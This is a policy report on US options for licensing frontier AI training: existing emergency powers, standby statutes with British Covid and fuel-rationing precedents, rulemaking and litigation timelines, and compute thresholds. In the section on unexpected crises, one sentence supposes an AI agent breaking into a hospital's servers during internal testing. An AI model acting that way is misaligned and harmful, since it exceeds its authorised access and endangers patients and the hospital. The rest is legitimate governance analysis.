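H.R. 9363 would set up an office with almost no authority, and the FRONTIER Act would do nearly the reverse. The center created by H.R. 9363 would have no power to make or enforce rules. If a company gave the center information, no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's activity related to that information. This restriction would probably make companies more willing to cooperate. A future licensing agency could inherit the center's skilled staff and test methods,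 but because of the restriction it might have to ask developers again for the evidence about their models.

### What the President could do without a new statute

The government can restrict a model quickly under powers it already has. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that day because it had no other way to be sure of complying.

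The directive came from the Commerce Department, and Anthropic restored customers' access to Fable 5 on July 1, as *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports. So the government got a frontier model off the market within hours and kept it off for 19 days without passing a law.

Export controls could not serve as a licensing regime. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off all users because it could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider controls that check users' nationality. A company with such controls could comply with the next directive and keep serving Americans. Export controls do require a company to get a license before it sends certain goods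 or technology abroad, but a training run by American staff on American computers involves no export.

Another candidate is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President, for national defense, put government orders ahead of other customers', allocate scarce materials and demand information from companies. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the information power to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025.

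The act would therefore be useful for finding out what developers are doing. The President would have only a weak legal argument for using its power to allocate materials and facilities to withhold chips from an unlicensed training run. Congress wrote that power to get supplies to the military, and the act puts restrictions on using it to control the general distribution of materials in the civilian market. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress periodically renews them, so a regime built on them would still depend on votes in Congress.

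The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) has the most promising wording. Once the President has declared a national emergency, he can regulate or prohibit many transactions "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise." But the emergency has to involve a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the main powers apply to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The law would fit a foreign developer that rents American computers fairly well, but it would not cover an American company that trains its own model at home unless the government relied on something like the company's foreign investors. The President also cannot use IEEPA to restrict trade in "informational materials", and a developer would surely argue that model weights or outputs count.

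The Supreme Court made a broad reading of IEEPA riskier in February 2026. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, a challenge to President Trump's tariffs under the act, the Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, that the act never mentions tariffs, and that no earlier President had used it to impose them.

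The ruling was about tariffs, so it leaves the power to block transactions in place, and AI licensing would not necessarily fail for the same reason. But the justices' reasoning makes licensing under IEEPA harder to defend. Roberts and two others also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects clear words from Congress before it accepts that a statute grants a power of great economic importance. The power to license frontier training would surely qualify, and IEEPA does not clearly grant it. Three more justices thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to reject the tariffs, so a government relying on a strained reading could not expect much help from them. Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs, but the government would have trouble fitting a license for domestic training into that exception.

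The best argument for using these powers anyway is that they can let the government act while it waits for a statute. The tariffs stayed in force for about a year before the Court struck them down, and an emergency licensing order might last as long. Congress passed both the aviation act and Sarbanes-Oxley in less time than that. In the meantime, the government could collect reports, test models and train staff, and that work would still be useful if a court later threw out the order.

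But a court could also suspend the order within days, and the government would have spent its scarce experts' time on a regime that never operated. A President can revoke an emergency order as easily as issue one, so developers might reasonably delay spending money on compliance. None of these statutes sets a standard for a safe model, so an official could forbid a training run on the first day but would have no test for deciding when to allow it.

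That makes existing powers much better suited to preparation than to licensing. The government can already test models whose developers agree to it. President Trump set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by executive order a few days before the June draft came out, according to Roll Call. Reviews like these could give future inspectors practice, but a developer that expected to fail could decline.

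The FRONTIER Act as introduced would close off part of this route by making its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause the same way. If the bill passed in that form, a President who had licensed developers under IEEPA on that ground would have to end the program or justify it on another. Congress could still create a licensing regime later, but the new statute could allow restrictions on that ground only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section.

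## Licensing bills drafted before they are needed

If existing powers cannot support a licensing regime, a government that wants one quickly in a crisis has to do some of the legislating beforehand. Standby legislation is a bill or statute prepared in advance, to be passed or triggered when the crisis comes. It takes three forms:

- A drawer bill is a finished text that the legislature has not voted on.
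- A dormant statute has already passed, but its powers stay unused until an official declares that some defined event has happened. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work this way if Congress passed the bill.
- A dormant statute with rules goes further, because the agency has also written the regulations and could accept applications on the day of the trigger.

The invented timeline at the start of the report gives an idea of how much time each could save. In that timeline, the bill appeared in month 2 and became law in month 14, and the final rule followed in month 32.

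| Ready before the crisis | Months from crisis to first full license | Months from crisis to first completed inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 | 48 |
| Drawer bill | 42 | 46 |
| Dormant statute | 30 | 34 |
| Dormant statute with rules | 12 | 16 |

A drawer bill saves only the two months of drafting, unless having an agreed text also speeds the bill through the legislature. A dormant statute saves far more time, but its supporters have to win the vote without the political pressure of a crisis.

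### The Coronavirus Act 2020

In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, which involved more than 950 people. The government later told Parliament that it had drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill as a result (Parallel Parliament, 2020). The bill went unused until Covid-19 arrived.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Core decision-making and political governance*, part of the official investigation into the pandemic, gives the dates on which ministers turned the draft into law:

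- On February 5, 2020, COBR, the government's emergency committee, decided to plan for an emergency bill.
- On March 2 it confirmed that it wanted a new bill rather than an order under an existing emergency statute.
- On March 11 it agreed the contents.
- On March 19 the government introduced the bill.
- On March 25 the bill became law, after three sitting days in Parliament.

The bill became law 6 days after it was introduced, but 49 days after the government decided to plan it. Although the government already had a draft, it spent 43 of those days deciding what it wanted and adapting the text. It also had a large majority and controlled the parliamentary timetable. An American sponsor who needs 60 votes in the Senate should not expect to pass a bill in three sitting days.

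The draft saved time. Clara Swinson, the senior health official responsible for much of the Covid legislation, told the Inquiry that the earlier work was a key reason there was time to pass the bill at all. *Covid-19* (Hammond and Sweeney, 2020), a Cabinet Office paper written ten days before the bill was introduced, describes how officials used the flu draft. Each department had to confirm that its clauses were still necessary, that measures rejected for flu were still unnecessary, and that nothing else was missing for this virus. Officials in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had already worked on the flu bill, which helped because the new one needed their governments' consent. The food department also reused a clause it had drafted for a no-deal Brexit, which would let ministers demand information from food companies.

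But the flu bill had large gaps. Its planners had not designed Cygnus to cover other kinds of pandemic, or how to stop a disease from spreading widely. The January 21 draft (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill*, 2020) lists 22 clauses on matters such as registering extra nurses, closing schools and certifying deaths. None of the headings mentions gatherings or isolating infectious people, both of which the final act covered. Professor King of University College London, who had advised a House of Lords committee on the bill, told a UK Parliament committee that the draft was the basis for "some of this enormous Act".

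The government imposed the first lockdown under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, not the Coronavirus Act. The Prime Minister announced the lockdown on March 23, the day MPs first debated the coronavirus bill. Ministers had already used the 1984 act on February 10 to detain and screen arriving passengers, five days after COBR decided to plan a bill. Parliament had updated the 1984 act in 2008, after the SARS epidemic, so ministers could use its powers within days, whereas the pre-drafted bill took seven weeks.

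Ministers did not use a second dormant statute, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets them make sweeping emergency regulations only when the need is urgent, and the regulations lapse after 7 days unless Parliament approves them and after 30 days unless ministers renew them. Officials expected about eight weeks before the Covid-19 peak, enough time to pass a bill, so they doubted the courts would find the situation urgent. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also quotes a briefing warning the Prime Minister that using the act would "undoubtedly signal lack of grip".

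A UK Parliament committee was not convinced by the legal argument and thought the 2004 act could have served as a stopgap while Parliament examined the bill properly. The Inquiry later asked for that use to be reviewed, and the UK government has agreed to include it in a review due by March 2027. An AI licensing bill should therefore have a trigger that a government can still use with a few weeks' warning.

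The speed also left Parliament little chance to examine the law. According to the Law Gazette, a magazine for British lawyers, the committee that had suggested the stopgap later found that the flu bill had never been public and had received no parliamentary scrutiny. MPs therefore had no chance to consider it during the three years officials spent preparing it. Swinson (2023) acknowledged in a witness statement that the emergency limited how broadly her department could assess the likely effects of its measures.

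### A fuel rationing plan nobody used

A dormant power can fail before anyone triggers it, as happened with gasoline rationing in the United States. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, a response to the oil embargo of 1973–74, required the President to prepare a standby rationing plan, which needed approval from both chambers of Congress. When President Carter submitted one in 1979, during another fuel shortage, the House voted it down.

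That November, Congress passed a law that let a new rationing plan stand unless lawmakers rejected it, but the President could normally start rationing only if the shortage reached about 20%. Congress let a plan stand in 1980, but no President ever used it. In 1984 the government destroyed billions of ration coupons it had printed in the 1970s.

The 1975 act left the hardest political decision, whether to accept a particular plan, for Congress to make later. A standby AI statute that required another vote before licensing began would have the same weakness, and its entry in the table would be too optimistic. The 20% condition was a separate problem, because the 1979 shortage caused long queues at gas stations without coming near that figure. A trigger can therefore be set too high for the kind of crisis that prompted it.

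### The AI drafts of 2024

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in April 2024 called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It proposed a new federal agency that would issue permits for frontier AI and treat systems of greater concern more strictly. The permit requirement would apply even without an emergency, and separate emergency powers would let the government act faster.

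One of the group's leaders had set out the reasoning behind this in 2023. The licensing body he proposed would define frontier AI by several rough measures at once, including training compute, the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model), training cost and predicted capabilities. It could revise the definition as the technology changed. Developers of plainly harmless systems, such as weather models, could get an exemption by filing a short form. In an emergency, the regulator could order one developer to stop, or begin a wider moratorium, which the President and eventually Congress would have to confirm. The outline gave no deadlines, staffing powers or budget, so it was far from a bill that could be kept ready to introduce.

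A bipartisan group of senators introduced a more detailed proposal, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, on December 19, 2024, 15 days before that Congress ended. It had no realistic chance of passing, but a later Congress could reuse the text. The full version is in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and bills.

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. It covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A developer's plan to release a model outside its own custody would trigger a review.

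Suppose the bill had passed and Northmoor wanted to release its 2 × 10^26 model. The longest permitted timetable, with no slippage, would be:

1. By month 6, the Commerce Department sets up an AI Safety Review Office.
2. By month 12, the office issues its regulations, designs an evaluation and writes the rubric for judging the results.
3. Northmoor runs the evaluation on its own model and sends in the results with a notice. If the office accepts the notice in month 12 and chooses to review the model, it must finish within 90 days, or about month 15.
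4. If the office prohibits the release, Northmoor can ask for a second review, which takes up to 90 days. An appeal to the Secretary of Commerce takes another 90. Used one after the other, they last until about month 21.

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. But the bill banned a model's release only after the office had prohibited it, so the text did not require Northmoor to wait during the first 90 days. The bill let the Secretary set timelines by regulation, and the review would have become a license only if those regulations included a waiting period. Northmoor could also have trained the model and used it internally without a review, though it would have had to follow the office's standards for testing and security.

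The bill's staffing provisions were more generous than its deadlines. It allowed 50 employees outside the normal civil service rules and required at least eight agencies to lend the office one or more people for a year. It authorized $50 million, but Congress would still have had to provide the money later. The President had to nominate the head of the office and the Senate had to confirm the choice, which could easily have taken up much of the year allowed for the rules. The office had up to 180 days after opening to produce its first organization chart, so the chart and the regulations could have come out in the same week.

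### What a standby AI statute has to settle

These drafts and the British experience suggest five matters that Congress should settle in the text, because each can otherwise hold up the regime after the trigger:

- Definitions that the agency can update. Under the Senate bill, Commerce could only recommend a new definition to Congress every two years. If the compute needed for a given capability halved each year (an invented rate), a model that took 10^26 operations when the statute passed would take about 3 × 10^24 five years later, far below the threshold. The agency should be able to lower the number by rule, within limits in the statute.
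- Interim authority. The statute itself should say what a developer must do to get a provisional license on the first day, and when that license expires. Otherwise existing developers must either stop or carry on unregulated until the rules are ready. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make them stop.
- Hiring powers. Besides exemptions from civil service pay rules, the text should name an existing official to run the agency until it has a permanent head.
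- Start-up funds. The trigger should release money that Congress has already appropriated, because the Senate bill's $50 million would have required another spending law.
- Court review. The text should say which court hears challenges, how soon a company must sue, and whether the rules stay in force meanwhile. The Senate bill provided an internal appeal but left all three of these questions to general law.

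The provision for interim authority probably matters most in the first months, since the agency can use it before it has tests or inspectors.

### Stale drafts, unexpected crises and abuse

Standby drafts go out of date, and AI drafts will go out of date quickly. The Senate bill gave an advisory role to the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, which Commerce renamed within six months. Keeping a draft current also takes people whom a government will want for more urgent work. According to a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), officials moved from pandemic planning to work on a no-deal Brexit in late 2018 and 2019, which slowed the remaining pandemic work until shortly before Covid-19 struck.

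Wrong names are easy to fix, and the British departments checked their old clauses in a few weeks. A wrong threshold or a missing power is more serious because it may go unnoticed until someone needs it. A small team with time set aside for an annual review would fix most of these errors at little cost. A dormant statute is harder to keep current than a bill kept in a drawer, because Congress must vote on any change the agency cannot make itself.

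A crisis may also be very different from the one the drafters imagined. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's servers during internal testing, the Senate bill's release review would not apply, because nobody had asked to release the agent. The British flu bill failed in a similar way.

One answer is to make the powers as general as possible, but then the government can use them for almost anything. In 1990 and 1991, the New Zealand Law Commission instead recommended separate laws for particular kinds of emergency, which legislators would debate and design beforehand, according to the Law Gazette's *Disdain of past legislation*. For AI, that would mean a statute that applies only to frontier developers but covers training, internal use and release, whatever type of harm had caused the alarm.

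The most serious objection is the risk of abuse, because a dormant power can pass to a government that the legislators who created it would never have trusted with it. President Trump's tariffs under IEEPA showed how far a later government can stretch an old power. An official with emergency control over AI licenses could punish a company for its politics or protect a favored one from competition.

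The Coronavirus Act had several protections that an AI statute could copy. Most of its powers expired after two years, ministers could switch individual powers on and off, and the government had to report to Parliament every two months. But every six months MPs could only vote to renew or reject the act as a whole, so they could not reject a single power. An AI statute should let MPs vote on each power separately.

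Publishing the draft early would also help. BIICL's *Final Report of the Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers* recommends this for any bill designed for a future health threat. Early readers also find mistakes. For instance, the Senate bill covered only models "accessible to users in the United States", which arguably excludes a model awaiting release, and a developer's lawyers would have quickly found that gap.

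Stronger safeguards can make a power less useful. Ministers avoided using the Civil Contingencies Act partly because of its short time limits and strict conditions. A sensible compromise for AI licensing would let the President start provisional licensing on modest evidence, but end it after perhaps six months unless Congress voted to continue it. That is long enough to collect applications and begin testing, though the government would have to defend the regime in Congress before it had issued any full licenses.

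## Federal rulemaking and court challenges

A licensing statute leaves most of the detail to an agency, whether Congress passes it during a crisis or years beforehand. Northmoor cannot apply for a license until the agency publishes its rules, and U.S. agencies usually make such rules through notice and comment.

### From draft to effective date

An important rule normally goes through seven steps:

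1. The agency gathers evidence, drafts the rule and estimates its costs and benefits. For the 16 rules in GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the time from the start of work to a published proposal ranged from 3 months to almost 9 years, with a median of about 20 months.
2. A White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, reviews the draft. It is supposed to finish within 90 days but can get extensions. Reviews averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011, according to ACUS, the federal body that studies administrative procedure. CEI's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, from a free-market think tank, puts the typical review at about two and a half months.
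3. The agency publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. A sample reported by the Cato Institute showed an average wait of 17 days between White House approval and publication.
4. The public comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
5. The agency revises the rule and writes a response to every significant comment. This has no fixed length and can take months or years.
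6. The White House reviews the revised rule, which takes about as long as the first review.
7. The agency publishes the final rule and waits for it to take effect. The wait is normally at least 30 days, or 60 for a "major" rule, such as one that affects the economy by $100 million or more a year.

Congress can use the 60 days to examine a major rule and can overturn it by a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate but can be vetoed by the President. Congress overturned a workplace ergonomics rule this way in 2001. An agency whose rule is overturned can't issue one that is substantially the same unless Congress passes a new law, so a licensing agency might have to go back to Congress and start again.

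Licensing rules can be long. In May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed a 139-page rule for very small reactors that contained 625 separate duties, according to *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026). The application form needs separate White House approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Officials told GAO in 2009 that complying with this act, and with another on how rules affect small businesses, took more resources than complying with newer requirements.

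### How long rules take in practice

GAO's two main studies suggest that rules take years, while the scholars Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that most take about a year. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure from different starting points.

For its 2009 study, GAO randomly chose 16 major or otherwise significant rules that four agencies had finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took an average of just over 4 years from the start of work to the final rule. The average was just over 1 year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, just over 3 at the Department of Transportation, 5½ at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and 7 at the Food and Drug Administration. The slowest rule, on drug labels for doctors, took nearly 14 years.

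The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was slower still. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covered all 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. They took 93 months on average, ranging from 15 months to 19 years.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) measures the time from proposal to final rule for the rules that the Interior Department proposed and finished from 1950 to 1990. Yackee and Yackee's government-wide figures, reported in The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013), also count from the proposal.

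| Study | Rules | Months from start of work | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2009 | 16 at four agencies | Mean just over 48 | Median about 12, mean about 20 |
| GAO, 2012 | 58 at OSHA | Mean 93 | Mean 39 |
| Yackee and Yackee, government-wide | Rules since 1983 | Not measured | Median 12, mean 18 |
| Yackee and Yackee, Interior | Proposals from 1976 to 1990 | Not measured | 65% within 12, about 90% within 24 |

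GAO's 16 rules took about as long as the government-wide average when measured from the proposal, so most of the gap between "four years" and "one year" is drafting time. The rest depends partly on whether the average is a mean or a median, because about a tenth of rules take more than three years and raise the mean above the median.

OSHA was slow even when measured from the proposal, taking 39 months to issue its standards. Experts and officials blamed added procedures, shifting priorities and the strict standard that courts apply to OSHA's evidence. The time required also depends on the type of rule. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen that timed only economically significant rules, starting from their first appearance on the government's published agenda. These took about 2.5 years, or over four years if the agency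 published an advance notice before its proposal.

All these averages leave out rules that agencies never finished. About 12% of Interior's proposals never became final rules. OSHA began work on a silica standard in 1997 and still hadn't issued it when GAO reported in 2012.

Many administrative law scholars think rulemaking has slowed, or "ossified," because courts, Congress and the White House have added so many requirements since the 1970s. The Interior data partly support this view. The department finished about 90% of its rules within a year of proposal until 1975, and 65% afterwards. But it also issued more rules in the later period and explained them better. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency now had to answer comments.

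The Yackees tested the idea more directly in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010). According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), they analyzed 14,495 rules begun from 1988 to 2006 and adjusted for deadlines, agency budgets and other factors. Rules that went through White House review finished sooner than comparable rules that didn't, except among those that had already taken more than about 21 months. The Yackees suspect that agencies pay more attention to rules they have to send to the White House.

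That is good evidence that White House review doesn't usually cause long delays after a proposal. It is little help in judging delays during drafting, which the Yackees didn't time and which took at least half the total time for most of GAO's 16 rules. An AI licensing office would have few other rules to work on, but it would have to hire its staff before they could draft anything.

The closest match to an AI license in GAO's sample is probably the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rule for private companies that planned to carry people into space. The industry was small and new, and the FAA already licensed its launches. The agency spent 11 months on the proposal and another 12 on the final rule.

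### Interim final rules and good cause

An agency can save most of a year by issuing an interim final rule, as DHS did for chemical plants, and considering comments afterwards. It needs a legal reason to skip the proposed rule. Congress sometimes provides one, as when it gave DHS six months to issue the chemical plant rule. The Administrative Procedure Act also exempts some subjects, including military and foreign affairs. Otherwise the agency has to find "good cause", meaning that taking comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

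GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), which has the same title as the 2009 study, examined 116 major interim final rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Agencies cited good cause for about 71% of them. Agencies often take this route in emergencies, and they used it or a similar one for 55 major rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. But GAO did not judge whether the agencies' reasons were valid, so its count does not show what a court would accept.

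Courts interpret the good cause exception to notice and comment narrowly. An agency that waits ten months and then claims there is no time for comments will probably lose, and a short statutory deadline is usually not enough by itself to establish good cause. A licensing agency would have its best case in the first weeks after a serious incident. The agency would be safer still if the licensing statute expressly allowed an interim final rule. The FRONTIER Act would instead require notice and comment for all three of its 180-day rules.

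The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule for AI chips on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a license to export advanced chips to most of the world. It also covered exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce could issue the rule without first proposing it because export control law exempts such rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's comment requirements.

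Companies had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, without any court involvement, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

A rule made through notice and comment is harder to undo, because the agency generally has to repeal it by the same procedure. But the procedure is slow, so the administration may change before a rule is finished, as happened with the compute reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024.

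OSHA's vaccination standard failed for a different reason. OSHA can issue an emergency temporary standard, which takes effect immediately, if workers face a "grave danger" and the standard is necessary to protect them. In 2012, GAO reported that OSHA had not issued one since 1983 because it found the necessary evidence hard to assemble.

On September 9, 2021, President Biden announced that large employers would have to require COVID-19 vaccination or weekly testing. OSHA published the standard 57 days later, on November 5, although it had averaged 93 months to issue a standard. The rule applied to employers with at least 100 workers and covered about 84 million people.

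A federal appeals court blocked OSHA's standard the next day. A second appeals court let it go ahead on December 17, but the Supreme Court blocked it again on January 13, 2022, by 6 votes to 3. OSHA withdrew it less than two weeks later.

The majority thought the challengers were likely to win because the law let OSHA regulate workplace dangers, and Covid-19 was a danger of everyday life. It also expected clear language from Congress for such a broad power, as three justices later did in the tariff case. A year of public comments would not have fixed either problem. A licensing agency with a statute written for AI would be in a much stronger position than OSHA was, provided its rule stayed within the statute.

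### Stays, vacatur and *Loper Bright*

Courts blocked the vaccination standard with stays, which suspend a rule while the case continues. Before granting a stay, a court considers whether the challenger is likely to win and whether, without the stay, it would suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair. The court also weighs the harm to other parties and the public interest. Northmoor would argue that it could never recover the months it lost if the agency unlawfully delayed its training run. The agency would answer that a catastrophe would also do the public irreparable harm.

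A court that finds a rule unlawful at the end of a case can vacate it, which cancels the rule and normally restores the law as it stood before. The agency then has to appeal or write a new rule. If the fault looks easy to fix, the court may send the rule back to the agency but leave it in force.

An agency that rushes a rule is most likely to lose in court over its procedure or reasoning. For example, it might fail to explain why it chose a threshold of 10^26 operations after several commenters offered evidence for a different one. Courts call a badly reasoned rule "arbitrary and capricious" and can vacate it even if Congress clearly gave the agency the power to regulate.

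A court can grant a stay within days, but a federal appeals court typically takes nine months to a year to reach a full decision. If the challenge has to start in a district court, that adds a stage, and Supreme Court review can add another year.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* shows how long a case can last when it goes through every stage. In February 2020, the fisheries service of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) published a rule that could make herring boats pay for government-required observers. A district court upheld the rule in 2021, and an appeals court upheld it in 2022. In June 2024, 52 months after publication, the Supreme Court sent the case back to be decided under a new legal test. NOAA has the shortest median time from proposal to final rule, three months, of the major rule-writing agencies in the Yackees' government-wide data.

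The *Loper Bright* test matters for any agency that reads its statute broadly. Since the *Chevron* decision of 1984, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, so judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they can find the agency's expertise persuasive.

A statute might require a license to "train" a frontier model, and the agency might decide that this includes fine-tuning, a smaller round of training that adapts an existing model. Courts applying *Chevron* would have accepted that interpretation if it was reasonable, but now it must be the best reading of the statute. A company that fine-tunes models therefore has a better chance of persuading a court to reject it.

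Congress can avoid much of this problem by expressly giving a decision to the agency. The FRONTIER Act does so by telling the Under Secretary to write criteria for which model changes count as substantial. It is less helpful on thresholds. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the Under Secretary could *increase* the compute threshold by rule. If a developer built a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the agency would struggle to convince a court that a power to raise the threshold included a power to lower it.

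### A license rule with a 180-day deadline

Suppose Congress enacts a licensing law on March 2, 2027, and gives the agency 180 days, until August 29, to issue its license rule. The dates below are invented. On the ordinary schedule, White House review and publication take a typical amount of time, but the agency drafts the rule fairly quickly. On the urgent schedule, every office treats the rule as its top priority and the public gets 30 days to comment instead of 60.

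| Step | Urgent schedule | Ordinary schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Agency finishes its draft | May 11, 2027 | November 30, 2027 |
| White House finishes its review | May 25, 2027 | February 15, 2028 |
| Agency publishes the proposal | June 1, 2027 | March 3, 2028 |
| Comment period ends | July 1, 2027 | May 2, 2028 |
| Agency finishes its revisions and responses | August 5, 2027 | October 3, 2028 |
| White House finishes its second review | August 19, 2027 | December 19, 2028 |
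| Agency publishes the final rule | August 26, 2027 | January 5, 2029 |
| Rule takes effect after 60 days | October 25, 2027 | March 6, 2029 |
| Rule takes effect if a court stays it for 12 months, then upholds it | October 25, 2028 | March 6, 2030 |
| New rule takes effect if a court vacates the first after a 12-month stay | January 30, 2030 | June 11, 2031 |

The last row assumes that the agency can reuse its draft but goes through the other steps again at ordinary speed.

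On the urgent schedule, the agency meets the deadline with three days to spare. One extra week of White House review would make it late. The agency would also have only five weeks to read and answer the comments and revise the rule, and a court would be most likely to find mistakes in that work.

On the ordinary schedule, the final rule is published 22 months after enactment, which is a respectable pace but 16 months late. Publication also falls 15 days before the next presidential inauguration. GAO noted in 2009 that whenever the White House had changed parties since 1981, the new administration had told agencies to delay recent rules for reconsideration. A license rule due to take effect that March would be an obvious candidate for such a delay.

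If no court intervenes, the urgent schedule puts the rule in force about 16 months sooner. If a court stays and then vacates the urgent rule, the replacement arrives about 11 months later than the ordinary rule would have. If those were the only two outcomes, and the ordinary rule was certain to survive, the urgent schedule would be faster on average unless its chance of failing in court was above about 60%. That favors the urgent schedule, but an agency that lost in court would have to spend 2029 rewriting its rule.

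An interim final rule would be quicker than either schedule. The agency could publish it on June 1, 2027, when it would otherwise publish the proposal, and put it into force that day if it also had legal grounds to waive the waiting period. Even a 12-month stay that ended in the agency's favor would delay the rule only until June 2028. But the agency would have to defend both the rule and its decision to skip public comment in court.

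### Missing the deadline

In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to the Yackees, the law professor Richard Pierce argued that agencies rarely meet statutory deadlines for rules. The FAA took almost 24 months to issue its space rule, though a law of December 2004 had given it 18. Many endangered species rules have to be final within a year of the proposal, but the Fish and Wildlife Service finished fewer than 60% of its endangered species rules in that time. Yackee and Yackee suggest that missing the deadline may have very little consequence for the agency.

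An agency normally keeps its power to issue a rule after a statutory deadline has passed, and a late rule is as binding as one issued on time. Anyone harmed by the delay can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed." The court can't write the rule itself, so it usually sets a new deadline, often after negotiations over what the agency can manage.

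Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking somewhat. The nine OSHA standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the other 49. Part of that difference may be because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some procedures.

Congress can strengthen a deadline by attaching an automatic consequence. A 1984 hazardous waste law banned the land disposal of certain wastes from fixed dates unless the EPA had set treatment standards by then. The EPA finished the last main group of standards in May 1990, the month of the final deadline.

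The AI equivalent would be a ban on unlicensed training that starts on day 180 even if the license rule isn't ready. Developers would have good reason to help the agency finish, and to hesitate before asking a court for a stay, since nobody could get a license while the rule was suspended. But if the agency was late, training would stop until it caught up. If the ban started only when the rule took effect, a developer that disliked the rule could keep training throughout the rulemaking and any stay.

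## Compute reporting and developer registries in the United States and Europe

While its license rule goes through public comment and perhaps a court case, an agency can start finding out who would need a license. The usual method is to require developers to come forward once they use more than a set amount of training compute. The US federal government, the European Union, California and New York have all imposed duties of this kind since 2023. The fastest led to compulsory demands for information within three months, but all four relied mainly on developers to identify themselves.

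### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations while the model makes a prediction, and about four more while the training program works out how to adjust the model. Suppose a company trains a dense model with 120 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

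6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 operations

That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a ninth of the 10^26 that American laws use. The company would have to notify the European Commission, but New York and California would not treat it as a frontier developer. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, estimates that a training run at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

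An inspector could check the compute a company reports against its hardware. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips perform about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 31 days. A company that reported a tenth of that total would have accounted for only about three days of use, and would have to explain how it used the chips for the other four weeks.

The formula is easy to misapply. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The correct calculation uses the 37 billion figure and gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, well above it.

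The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model generates practice answers and the training program adjusts the model to favor the better ones. If the company in the example had trained on only 13 trillion tokens, its total would be 9.4 × 10^24 operations, and it would not have to notify anyone. If it then used reinforcement learning on 1 trillion tokens of the model's own answers, generating and learning from them would take roughly eight operations per parameter per token. This would add about 10^24 operations and put the model over the threshold.

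New York's law, *S. 8828*, and the FRONTIER Act both count compute from reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward their thresholds. But an agency would need the developer's records to check the total, because outsiders can't see how many practice answers a model generated during reinforcement learning.

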